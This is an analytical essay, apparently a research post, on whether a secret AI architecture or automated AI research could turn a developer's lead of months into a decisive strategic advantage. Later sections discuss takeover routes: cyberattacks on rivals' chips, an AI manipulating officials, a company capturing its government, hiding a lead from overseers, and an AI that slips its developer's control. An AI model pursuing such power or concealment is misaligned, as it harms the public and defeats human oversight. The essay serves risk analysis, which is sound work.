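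If AI assistance was the main cause in 2026, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, since it has similar models. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of AI roughly tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost stopped rising. This suggests that AI assistance was not the main cause, though the experiments may have become better, and any gains would take months to reach a finished model.

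The acceleration at Anthropic may also be smaller than it looks. METR estimates that it was twofold, but the figure drops to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of tests. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits the data about as well with a one-off jump from the larger Mythos model and a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Hiring and noise are also possible explanations.

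The slow spread of reasoning training seems to best explain how Anthropic's acceleration began, and AI assistance probably became more important during 2026. If that explanation is right, OpenAI stayed better at reasoning training than Anthropic for about a year, even though DeepSeek had published a working recipe in January 2025. But Anthropic's models were only two to seven months behind OpenAI's during that time, so the company was evidently making up some of the difference in other ways.

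### Secrets in other industries

Manufacturers have also tended to lose their secrets within about a year. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Competitors typically learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how it worked within about a year of its development. The information leaked in much the same ways as in AI, including through departing staff, conversations between engineers, shared suppliers, and taking products apart.

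Competitors couldn't catch up with information alone. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products and found that imitating a product took about 70% as long as developing it. An AI company that already has the chips and a working training pipeline can probably copy an architecture faster than that.

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh asked 1,478 American industrial research laboratories how they protected their inventions, in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). On average, the laboratories said each method had been effective for this share of their innovations:

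| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Being first | 53% | 38% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

An architecture that makes training cheaper is more like a new manufacturing process than a new product, because customers buy the result without seeing how the company made it. Secrecy worked more often than being first for processes, and about as often for products. A company with a visibly new capability might do better to release it quickly and start on the next one.

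A year is a much bigger lead in AI than in most of the industries in these surveys. A chemical company that got a competitor's process a year late could still use it profitably for decades. An AI developer a year behind would be trying to sell a model that several others had already surpassed.

### Secrets that never came out

Like Merton's evidence on discoveries, these records leave out secrets that are still hidden, so they probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose AI companies made secret discoveries at a steady rate over the past three years, and the secrets lasted two years on average. Slightly less than half would have come out by now, after an average of only nine months. The rest, including nearly all the long-lived ones, would still be unknown.

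Public test scores also leave out unreleased models. Lifland (2026) noticed in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Anthropic's December figures included an internal model with an AECI score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for its best public model. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 28 points a year, that difference equals three months of progress. Its competitors presumably have unreleased models too, so the difference doesn't show how far ahead Anthropic is.

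The scores still limit how large a hidden advantage could be. A company that used a tenfold better architecture in its released models would be about ten months ahead of a rival with equal compute, unless the rival had a comparable secret. No company has had a lead that long over its closest competitors since GPT-4. If a large architectural secret exists today, the company that has it is probably keeping it out of its products, hasn't yet trained a full-size model with it, or is using it to make up for a weakness elsewhere.

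## How a lead changes when AI systems do the research

AI systems do a growing share of AI research. A better model speeds up its owner's research, which produces a still better model, and the cycle repeats. Under these conditions, a developer's lead in capability can grow greatly even if its rivals stay the same number of months behind.

Suppose a leader's research runs at twice the normal pace for six months while a follower's stays at the normal pace. The leader makes 12 months of normal progress and the follower makes six, so the gap grows by six months of normal progress. But if the follower speeds up in the same way once its own models are good enough, it will still reach each level of capability the same number of calendar months after the leader.

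The table below measures capability in months of normal progress. Each company's pace doubles when its capability reaches 12 months and doubles again at 24.

| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Gap in capability | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 months |
| 6 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 6 months |
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 24 | 6 months |

After a year, the leader's models are better by an amount that used to take two years, but the follower will match them six months later. A real follower might take longer because it has fewer chips, or less time if it can buy the leader's models or learn its methods.

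### A model of a leader and a follower

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts these influences into equations. The paper is about how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development, but its equations also describe how a lead changes. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's monthly progress is

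φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here F is the leader's capability, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model that capable. φ(F) rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. K is the leader's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share it spends on making models more capable, set at one half. The exponent ε is also one half, so four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. With these values, the leader takes about 15 months to go from 0 to 0.5 and three more to reach 1, for a total of 18.

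The follower's monthly progress has two parts:

own research + δ × (F − F_B)

The follower's capability, F_B, grows through its own research and through diffusion, which is what the follower learns from the leader. The follower's research speeds up as its compute and models improve, just as the leader's does. Diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader. Gan sets the diffusion rate, δ, at 10.6%, so diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month.

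The follower starts six months behind. After 18 months under both equations, the leader's capability is 1 and the follower's is about 0.35. The capability gap has grown elevenfold, from 0.06 to 0.65, but the time gap has shrunk to about five months because a wider capability gap gives the follower more to learn.

Gan's main result concerns a leader that stops. In the model, a follower six months behind then needs 12 months to catch up. This scenario is not purely hypothetical, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he hopes for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

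A simplified example shows why it takes twice as long as the lag. Suppose the gap is six units and the follower advances one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. At that speed it would need six months. But as the gap closes there is less left to learn, and eventually the follower has to rely mostly on its own 0.2. If its own research stays constant, the catch-up time is

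ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is diffusion divided by own research at the start. Here u is 4 and δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133, which gives 12 months.

The 12-month figure is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the diffusion rate to fit. The model's estimate that diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress depends on those judgements, and nobody has measured that share. In the model, a follower with the leader's compute and no diffusion would catch up in 4.4 months, less than its six-month lag, because its research keeps accelerating while the leader stands still.

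If secrecy halved the rate of diffusion, the catch-up time would rise from 12 months to about 15. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter would raise it to 13.5 months. Smooth diffusion is a reasonable description of how a leader's many secrets spread, but a poor one for any single architecture, because a rival either has it or doesn't. At a diffusion rate of 10.6% a month, the average piece of the leader's advantage takes about nine months to reach the follower. That is close to the year or so that a company might keep a secret architecture to itself.

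### How much faster research has become

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on AI use in research. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the humans worked.

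A day of an agent's work is worth less than a day of a human's. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up in November, still describes the agents' performance as uneven. Researchers still use them heavily. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000.

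These figures describe how much work agents do, not how fast the models improve. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is a more direct measure, though Mowshowitz gives its interval as about 1.3x to 3x. He says the estimate rose from about 1.7x to 1.9x when Anthropic added recent internal models to the data. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so research that depends on judgement may have sped up less.

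If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If methods normally provide half to two thirds of it and compute growth stays the same, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.
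2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, keeping the doubled pace may require a speedup of about 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which fits the calculation surprisingly well. But METR, in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because it was small and people are bad at answering such questions. The calculation also starts from METR's doubling, and would give a much smaller speedup if the true acceleration were only 1.3 times.

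A speedup adds to a company's lead only if its rivals speed up less. If the leader runs at 2x and its rival at 1.5x, the capability gap grows by half a month of normal progress each month, or six months in a year. Nobody has published comparable estimates of the speedups at several companies. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure", so outsiders may find it harder to see differences between companies' speedups.

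### When acceleration sustains itself

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without needing more chips. The obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that developers have already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data.

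Whether research can overcome this difficulty depends on the returns to research effort, written r, which is roughly the percentage by which methods improve when research effort rises by 1%. Suppose AI does all the research, so that better methods let the same chips do proportionally more of it. If r is 1.5, a 10% increase in effort improves methods by 15%. That adds 15% to research effort, which improves methods by another 22.5%, and so on. If r is 0.7, the same 10% increase improves methods by 7%, then by another 4.9%, and the gains keep shrinking. An explosion, in which each gain is larger than the last, therefore requires r to be above 1.

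*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, so a developer five weeks behind the leader would be behind by what is now a year of progress.

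Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate how large a software intelligence explosion might be once AI research is fully automated. They give about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A three-month lead would be equal to nine months of normal progress at three years of progress per year, and 30 months at ten years per year.

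The feedback doesn't yet seem strong enough to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents launched, the gain has been about 9% per point and rising, according to a rough calculation from engineers' reported speedups. That calculation came out in September, before METR's findings on Anthropic. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, also think research hasn't reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

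### Whether a shortage of compute would stop it

The estimates of r assume that research output grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software can't manufacture more chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* shows that if compute has a weight of two thirds in research and labour one third, doubling labour alone raises research output by only 26% (2^⅓ ≈ 1.26). This would cut r to about a third of its estimated value, bringing Ho and Whitfill's range down to between 0.4 and 0.6. Any acceleration would then fade unless the supply of chips also grew.

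Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one of their models, extra labour could largely replace compute, but in the other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, it was of little use without more compute.

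Even with a strong compute bottleneck, software progress might speed up a lot before it reaches the limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a standard economic formula in which labour and compute each limit how much the other can contribute. With a typical parameter value and a fixed supply of chips, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make software progress at most about 30 times faster than it is today.

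Recent evidence from the laboratories is mixed. OpenAI says compute limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. In August, its researchers who run experiments ran a record number on average, but the company's supply of compute had also grown significantly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. Better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can sometimes predict the results of large runs from very small ones. In a July note for METR, the economists Cunningham and Whitfill concluded that the evidence for each proposed bottleneck was less than overwhelming, so they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

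This bottleneck probably affects architecture research more than most other research. A design like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, has to be tested at scale. Time is also a limit. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Improving an existing model after training takes much less time, but changing its architecture usually means training a new one.

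### Using a model before anyone else can

A developer can use a new model for its own research months before customers get it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". In the same post, quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Sottiaux said the team had become productive enough to bring some of its plans forward by six months.

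Those plans were for products, so the remark is weak evidence about how much Astra sped up research. Sottiaux also had an interest in praising a model that OpenAI had just started selling. But a leader keeps its advantage even after a model goes on sale. Days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced a mathematical proof by an internal model that it called significantly more capable than Astra. A competitor that buys the leader's best public model may therefore always be a generation behind.

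Gan's equations can give a rough estimate of how much using older models would slow a rival's research, because the pace of research depends on the capability of the model that helps with it. If a rival had the leader's other resources but had to use models three months older, its research would be about 9% slower than the leader's in month 3 and about 37% slower by month 15, when models are improving much faster. The same delay in releasing models therefore gives the leader a larger advantage as progress accelerates.

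A rival with good unreleased models of its own loses much less. How much a company can afford to use its models also matters, and Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, names both early access and large budgets for running agents. Liberty adds that a company has to be good at organising the work, so one that uses a slightly weaker model well could gain more than a rival with a stronger one.

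The strongest models can also be too risky to use freely. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, OpenAI allocated 59% fewer chips to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. Researchers moved to other, presumably weaker models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

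Liberty asks whether a private lead grows faster than the advance behind it spreads to rivals. It could, if each unreleased model helps build the next before rivals have caught up with the last. Keeping a model private for longer increases this benefit and prevents rivals from distilling the model, but the company forgoes the revenue that pays for its chips.

### A secret architecture compared with more chips

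Either an architecture with a tenfold advantage or ten times as many chips would let a company train a much better model. The two can affect its research differently, because extra chips help with all of its computing, while an architecture may save compute only in training or only in running the finished model.

Suppose AI does all the research, and its pace depends equally on the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. The pace is then the square root of the two multiplied together:

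| Advantage | AI researchers | Experiments | Research pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the chips | 10x | 10x | 10x |
| Architecture that makes training and running ten times cheaper | 10x | 10x | 10x |
| Architecture that makes only training ten times cheaper | 1x | 10x | 3.2x |
| Architecture that makes only running ten times cheaper | 10x | 1x | 3.2x |

The table leaves out duplicated work, which would lower all these figures. It also leaves out the benefit of using a better model for the research, and it assumes that an experiment consists mainly of training a model. On these assumptions, an architecture can at best help as much as the chips, and it helps less if it saves compute in only one place.

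A new architecture could speed up research more than extra chips would if it gave AI a new ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between having more AI labour and having AI that can do more kinds of work, and finds that whichever grows more slowly eventually limits research. For example, if people have to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, even an unlimited number of AI agents can speed up the whole only tenfold. More chips would help with that tenth only indirectly, by making it possible to train a more capable model. An architecture that let a model keep learning on the job might allow it to take over some of that tenth.

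Rivals' agents may also be slow to find an equivalent architecture. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI will help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures, so progress could come in spurts. If architecture and other software each account for half the cost of reaching some capability, agents that eliminated the non-architecture half would only double overall efficiency. A company with a better architecture could then keep improving while its rivals stalled.

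Unlike chips, a secret architecture can leak. Suppose one doubles a company's research pace, and rivals start using it after a year. By then the company has gained an extra 12 months of normal progress. Its rivals, now also working at double pace, need six months to make the same progress, so the company keeps a six-month lead, at least until its later discoveries leak as well. If extra chips had doubled its pace instead, the advantage would have continued into the second year. A rival with a tenth of the chips, adding to them at the industry's rate of about 3.3-fold a year, would need almost two years just to reach the leader's current supply. For most kinds of architecture, an equal advantage in compute would probably compound for longer, although it would cost far more to acquire.

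## Whether a lead of months could become decisive strategic advantage

A developer has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other resources would let it dominate the world, whether or not it tries to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). A unipolar takeoff is a rapid rise in AI capability that leaves one project or state with such an advantage and no comparable rival. OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 lasted almost a year but did not bring it close to a decisive strategic advantage.

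For a secret architecture to give its owner a decisive advantage, five things would have to happen:

- the architecture is much better than anything rivals have;
- the secret lasts long enough to matter;
- the lead grows as AI systems take over research;
- the leader turns better AI into economic, military or political power;
- rivals and governments fail to stop it.

Large private advantages have been rare. The transformer is the only clear example between 2012 and 2023 of an architectural advance big enough to provide one, and Google published it. If 100 people knew a company's secret design, the company might have it to itself for about a year. A lead that grows because the leader's AI speeds up its research looks more plausible than it used to, since AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic. But nobody has shown that one laboratory is speeding up much more than its closest rivals.

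Multiplying the chances of these steps as if they were independent understates the chance of completing them all, because an enormous discovery would make every later step easier. If a developer has already made a large discovery and each of the other four steps has an independent 50% chance, the chance of all four is 6%. Suppose instead that one large discovery in ten is so powerful that each step has a 90% chance, while for the rest each step has about a 46% chance, which keeps the average at 50%. The chance of all four steps is then 10%, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the rare enormous discoveries.

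### The length of the takeoff and the gap between projects

Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, with the usual gap between competing projects. From earlier technology races, such as those to build nuclear weapons and launch satellites, he estimated that this gap is typically a few months to a few years. If the takeoff lasts hours or days, the first project will almost certainly complete it before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. He thought a takeoff lasting months or a few years could go either way.

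Gaps between the leading AI companies are now at the short end of Bostrom's range. Anthropic took two to seven months to match each of OpenAI's leading models from o1 to GPT-5.2. With gaps that short, one project would finish alone only if the takeoff were very fast. In Gan's scenario, for example, the second half of the transition from automated engineering to AI that surpasses every human scientist takes three months.

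Bostrom also pointed out that a project using a worse approach might need many months to switch, even if it could watch the leader closely. If rivals needed five or six months to test and train a new architecture, the leader in Gan's scenario would have enough time to complete the second half of its climb in capability.

### A few insights or many shared pieces

Whether one project can get that far ahead depends partly on where progress comes from. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a small team might find a few deep insights into how to build a mind, after which its AI could improve itself with little outside help. Hanson thought architecture mattered less and that an AI would mostly need a vast amount of accumulated knowledge and skill. He expected many groups to build useful pieces and trade them, so a project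 that worked alone would fall behind.

Neither view fits modern AI completely. The transformer is a single idea, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute to it most of the efficiency gain they could explain over eleven years, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But transformers became as capable as they are only after developers trained them on much of what people have written, using chips and software from many companies, much as Hanson would have expected.

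Hanson was also closer to the truth about AIs sharing what they have learned. Distillation has made this fairly easy, even between models with different architectures, whereas Yudkowsky had argued that AIs with different designs would find it hard.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Even if progress is gradual and widely shared, one project might pull far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast, and asked how large a technological lead had been enough to win wars. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had an advantage over the entire world of 1910 like that of a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent, enough to win about 90% of the time. If a 30-year lead would have been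 decisive then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be decisive at the faster pace.

In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public ideas plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private ideas is ahead, even if the rest of the world combined innovates faster. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Given a takeoff of this kind, he put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

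Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his argument contained a serious mistake. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a leader has 120 private ideas and everyone else gains 10 ideas a month, so the leader is 12 months ahead. If the pace rises to 100 ideas a month and nearly all the new ideas are public, those 120 ideas give a lead of only 1.2 months. To stay 12 months ahead, the leader would need 1,200 private ideas.

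This correction especially weakens the case for a single secret architecture. A tenfold multiplier stays tenfold as the whole field speeds up, so the lead it gives, measured in months, keeps shrinking. The developer can stay ahead longer only by using the architecture to make further discoveries and keeping those secret too.

Kokotajlo also seems to overstate the value of a short lead in his original scenario. It ends with a leader six months ahead, which he equates to 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. His earlier conversion gives 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he thought would be enough.

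A decisive advantage is still possible after the correction. A commenter asked whether it might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. Both probably matter, because the leader must be able to do something nobody else can and finish it before others catch up. Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough lead.

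### Christiano's case for gradual progress

*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is the best-known case against a sudden takeover by one project. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already brings almost as much growth and military power. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one year. A leader would therefore face rivals, companies and armies that already used very capable AI.

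One objection is that humans have had vastly more effect on the world than chimpanzees, despite having fairly similar brains. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. Developers do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should improve more steadily.

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021. Yudkowsky doubted that a powerful system's slightly weaker predecessors would have nearly as much effect. A system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs might have far less than 95% of the ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added fairly little to existing AI technology, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. An hour before the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago, the reactor was close to working but wasn't producing nearly as much power as it would once the reaction sustained itself.

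The evidence since 2021 is mixed. AI capabilities have improved through a long series of models, and several companies have stayed close to one another, as Christiano's view suggests. But world output would have to grow about 19% a year to double in four years, and it still grows around 3% a year, even though AI can now do work that few people can. Yudkowsky had expected economic change to lag well behind AI progress, because regulation and other institutions slow adoption. If this lag continues, a powerful new system could arrive in a world less prepared than Christiano expected.

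Christiano puts the chance of a faster transition at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes, he agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerates. He found it much less plausible that a company could do this. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could gain control of it through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps some trickery.

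### Byrnes's undiscovered design

A secret architecture would matter most if it were a completely different and far more powerful kind of AI. Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects someone to find one (*Foom & Doom 1*, 2025). He thinks the human brain has a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a mostly uniform learning algorithm. The genome is too small to specify an extremely complicated design, yet people invented science and computers with brains that evolved on the savannah.

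His estimates for such a system are extraordinarily low:

| Requirement | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Hardware to train a human-level system | About one gaming graphics card |
| Time to train it | A couple of weeks, with the work spread over many chips |
| Research from first impressive results to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for that research | 0 to 2 years |

If these guesses are right, a small team could do all of this without selling anything. It would need little money for chips, and engineers who would otherwise work on a product could improve the AI instead. Customers would have no model to probe or distill. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. If 5% of them joined a leading rival each year and one in three of those passed on the secret, the first leak would come after four years on average.

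Low compute requirements would also make the design easier to copy. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once they know how it works, and he thinks much of the research leading up to it is appearing in public. A leak could therefore end the lead almost at once. He argues, however, that the first powerful system would have a large advantage before others could use theirs. It could acquire more chips, which would make it better at acquiring still more.

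A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* doubts that a simple core means quick development. Much of the core of modern language models would fit in a 30-page guide, but researchers needed many years to develop it. Developers could also combine a new approach with existing language models, which would make the transition more gradual. Byrnes argues in the original post that a gradual transition would require a bottleneck that slowed a new system after it became impressive but before it became superhuman, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be. That is weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has built the system and its bottlenecks might become obvious only once someone does.

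In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, Byrnes also admits some surprise at how capable language models have become and says he no longer uses the word "plateau" for their future. He still thinks they struggle more the further they get from what people have already done.

Byrnes's scenario is still possible, but it requires an undiscovered design, very low compute requirements and a very short path to superintelligence. An architecture that makes today's models ten times cheaper to train would give a developer a much smaller advantage.

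### What a leader could do in six months

Suppose a company has much better AI than anyone else for six months, while factories, armies and laws stay as they are. Its fastest gains would come from work done entirely on computers. Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* explains that if AI can do most kinds of work, the amount of AI a country can run will matter to its economic power much as labour does today.

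A rough calculation suggests that a six-month lead would make the company very rich but not dominant. Suppose it has 2 million chips, and each does the work of two professionals who earn $100,000 a year. In six months they would do $200 billion worth of work, or about 0.3% of world output over that period. An architecture that let each chip do ten times as much work could raise this to around 3%, though the price of such work would probably fall as the supply grew. Discoveries that no person could have made might be worth far more, but customers would need time to use them.

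Physical projects would take longer. Suppose a new drone force normally needs 6 months of design, 18 months to build factories and produce the drones, and 12 months to train operators. Even if AI finished the design instantly, the remaining steps would take 30 months. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky made a similar point that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference when testing and approval take most of the time. He expects such delays to last until an AI can get around them, for example by manipulating officials or building new technology without permission.

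Cyberattacks are an exception, because the attacker doesn't need a factory. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company, and a leader with much better models could find weaknesses faster than others could repair them. The leader might steal rivals' research, disrupt their training runs or take over their chips. A better AI can find more of what Byrnes calls "free energy", meaning unexploited opportunities such as these weaknesses and people whom an AI could manipulate.

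Disabling computers is much easier than controlling a country. The leading developer would also have to stop nuclear-armed states from retaliating, which would include finding their missile submarines. Better software could help analyse signals from existing sensors, but it couldn't install new ones in the ocean.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, but it didn't dominate the world. It had only about 50 bombs by the middle of 1948 and little wish to use them for conquest. As Kokotajlo argued, the Soviet bomb shows how slowly a stolen secret can spread. The American monopoly also shows how hard it can be to turn a technological lead into control, even for a country with a large army and the world's biggest economy.

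A company has neither of those, and the police can reach its staff, buildings and electricity supply. It would probably need its government's help, or control over that government. Better AI could help it write persuasive messages for each official and voter, or make ministers rely on its advice, but there are few elections or major laws in any six months. A government that had the company's cooperation could do much more, because it could combine the AI with existing weapons and intelligence agencies.

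A tenfold better architecture is worth about ten months of progress at the current pace, so it seems far too small an advantage for world domination. After a software intelligence explosion, though, ten months could equal many years of progress at today's pace. An AI that much more capable might find quick routes to power that people haven't thought of. The AI itself might also hold the decisive advantage if its developer had lost control of it, which was one of Kokotajlo's original worries.

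### Whether anyone would notice

A company could hide a large lead by using its best model only for internal research and selling a weaker one. Secrecy usually gets harder as a project grows, because more people know about it. AI agents reduce this problem, because a few senior researchers could direct thousands of them while most other employees knew little about the results.

Satellite photographs would show the company's data centres but not whether the chips inside were serving customers or running experiments. An efficient architecture would make outside estimates even less reliable, because the company could train a much better model without building anything new. After years of exaggerated claims about AI, an employee who tried to warn the public might struggle to get attention without records or a demonstration.

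Complete secrecy would still be difficult. The company would have to explain its spending to investors, and analysts might notice that it had far more chips than its customers seemed to need. Rivals hear gossip, and foreign intelligence agencies would look for this kind of breakthrough. Competitors and governments would probably learn that something important was happening, but they could easily underestimate how far ahead the company was.

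*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how a delay in noticing affects competition. In its model, two firms choose how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause at 0 to full speed at 1. Safety research advances at a speed between these extremes. If the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this risk by pacing, which means improving their AI only as fast as safety research allows.

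Each firm can see the other's progress only after a delay *L*, when a new model comes out. Suppose a firm doing safety research advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. If one firm cheats by secretly going at full speed, it leads by *L* × (1 − *g*) when its rival finds out. With a six-month delay and *g* equal to one half, that lead is three months of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but both firms now move at the same speed, so the lead never closes.

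The effect of the delay depends on how dangerous racing is. If the risk is low enough, pacing fails no matter how quickly firms release models. If the risk is high enough, each firm prefers pacing even when it can't see what the other is doing. At intermediate levels, pacing works only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh therefore conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an evaluator such as METR. This would help only if rivals learned the results, but Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's report.

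A secret architecture would make the problem worse than in the model, which gives both firms the same top speed. If the architecture doubled one firm's top speed, six months of secret racing against a rival moving at half the original top speed would put that firm nine months ahead instead of three (6 × (2 − 0.5)). The lead would also keep growing after the rival noticed, because the rival's top speed would still be lower.

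### Seizure, sabotage and sharing

A government that discovered the lead could take control of the company. This would make it much harder for the company to dominate anyone, but the government would then have the AI as well as an army, so other countries might feel less safe. The government might also have to act before it had enough evidence to tell an ordinary commercial lead from a dangerous one.

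Other countries could threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states use such threats to deter one another from seeking AI dominance, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, attacks on data centres. The threat works best against projects that need huge, visible sites. After an attack, a better architecture could let a country continue with its remaining chips, and attackers can't destroy an idea that many engineers remember. If Byrnes is right about the gaming graphics card, there would be hardly anything to attack. Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres could also start the kind of war the policy is meant to prevent.

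Rivals could instead pool their chips. If three rivals, each with as much compute as the leader, combined it for a single training run, the lead provided by a tenfold architectural gain would shrink to about five months. Kokotajlo doubted that coalitions would work well in AI because he thought progress depended heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. That argument seems weaker now that AI agents do much of the work and can share code and results instantly, though companies would still have to trust one another with their secrets.

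The leader could also share the architecture, perhaps in return for promises about how others would use it. Rivals would soon catch up, and no single company would be in control. Byrnes warns that sharing the architecture for the kind of AI he expects could make things worse, because many more groups would then race to superintelligence. Sharing an ordinary efficiency improvement looks much safer, but a company that had spent billions of dollars to get ahead would have little reason to do so voluntarily.

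### Agreeing to slow down

Agreements to pace AI development have more support than they did a few years ago. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics warned that government rules on pacing could mainly protect the largest companies from competition.

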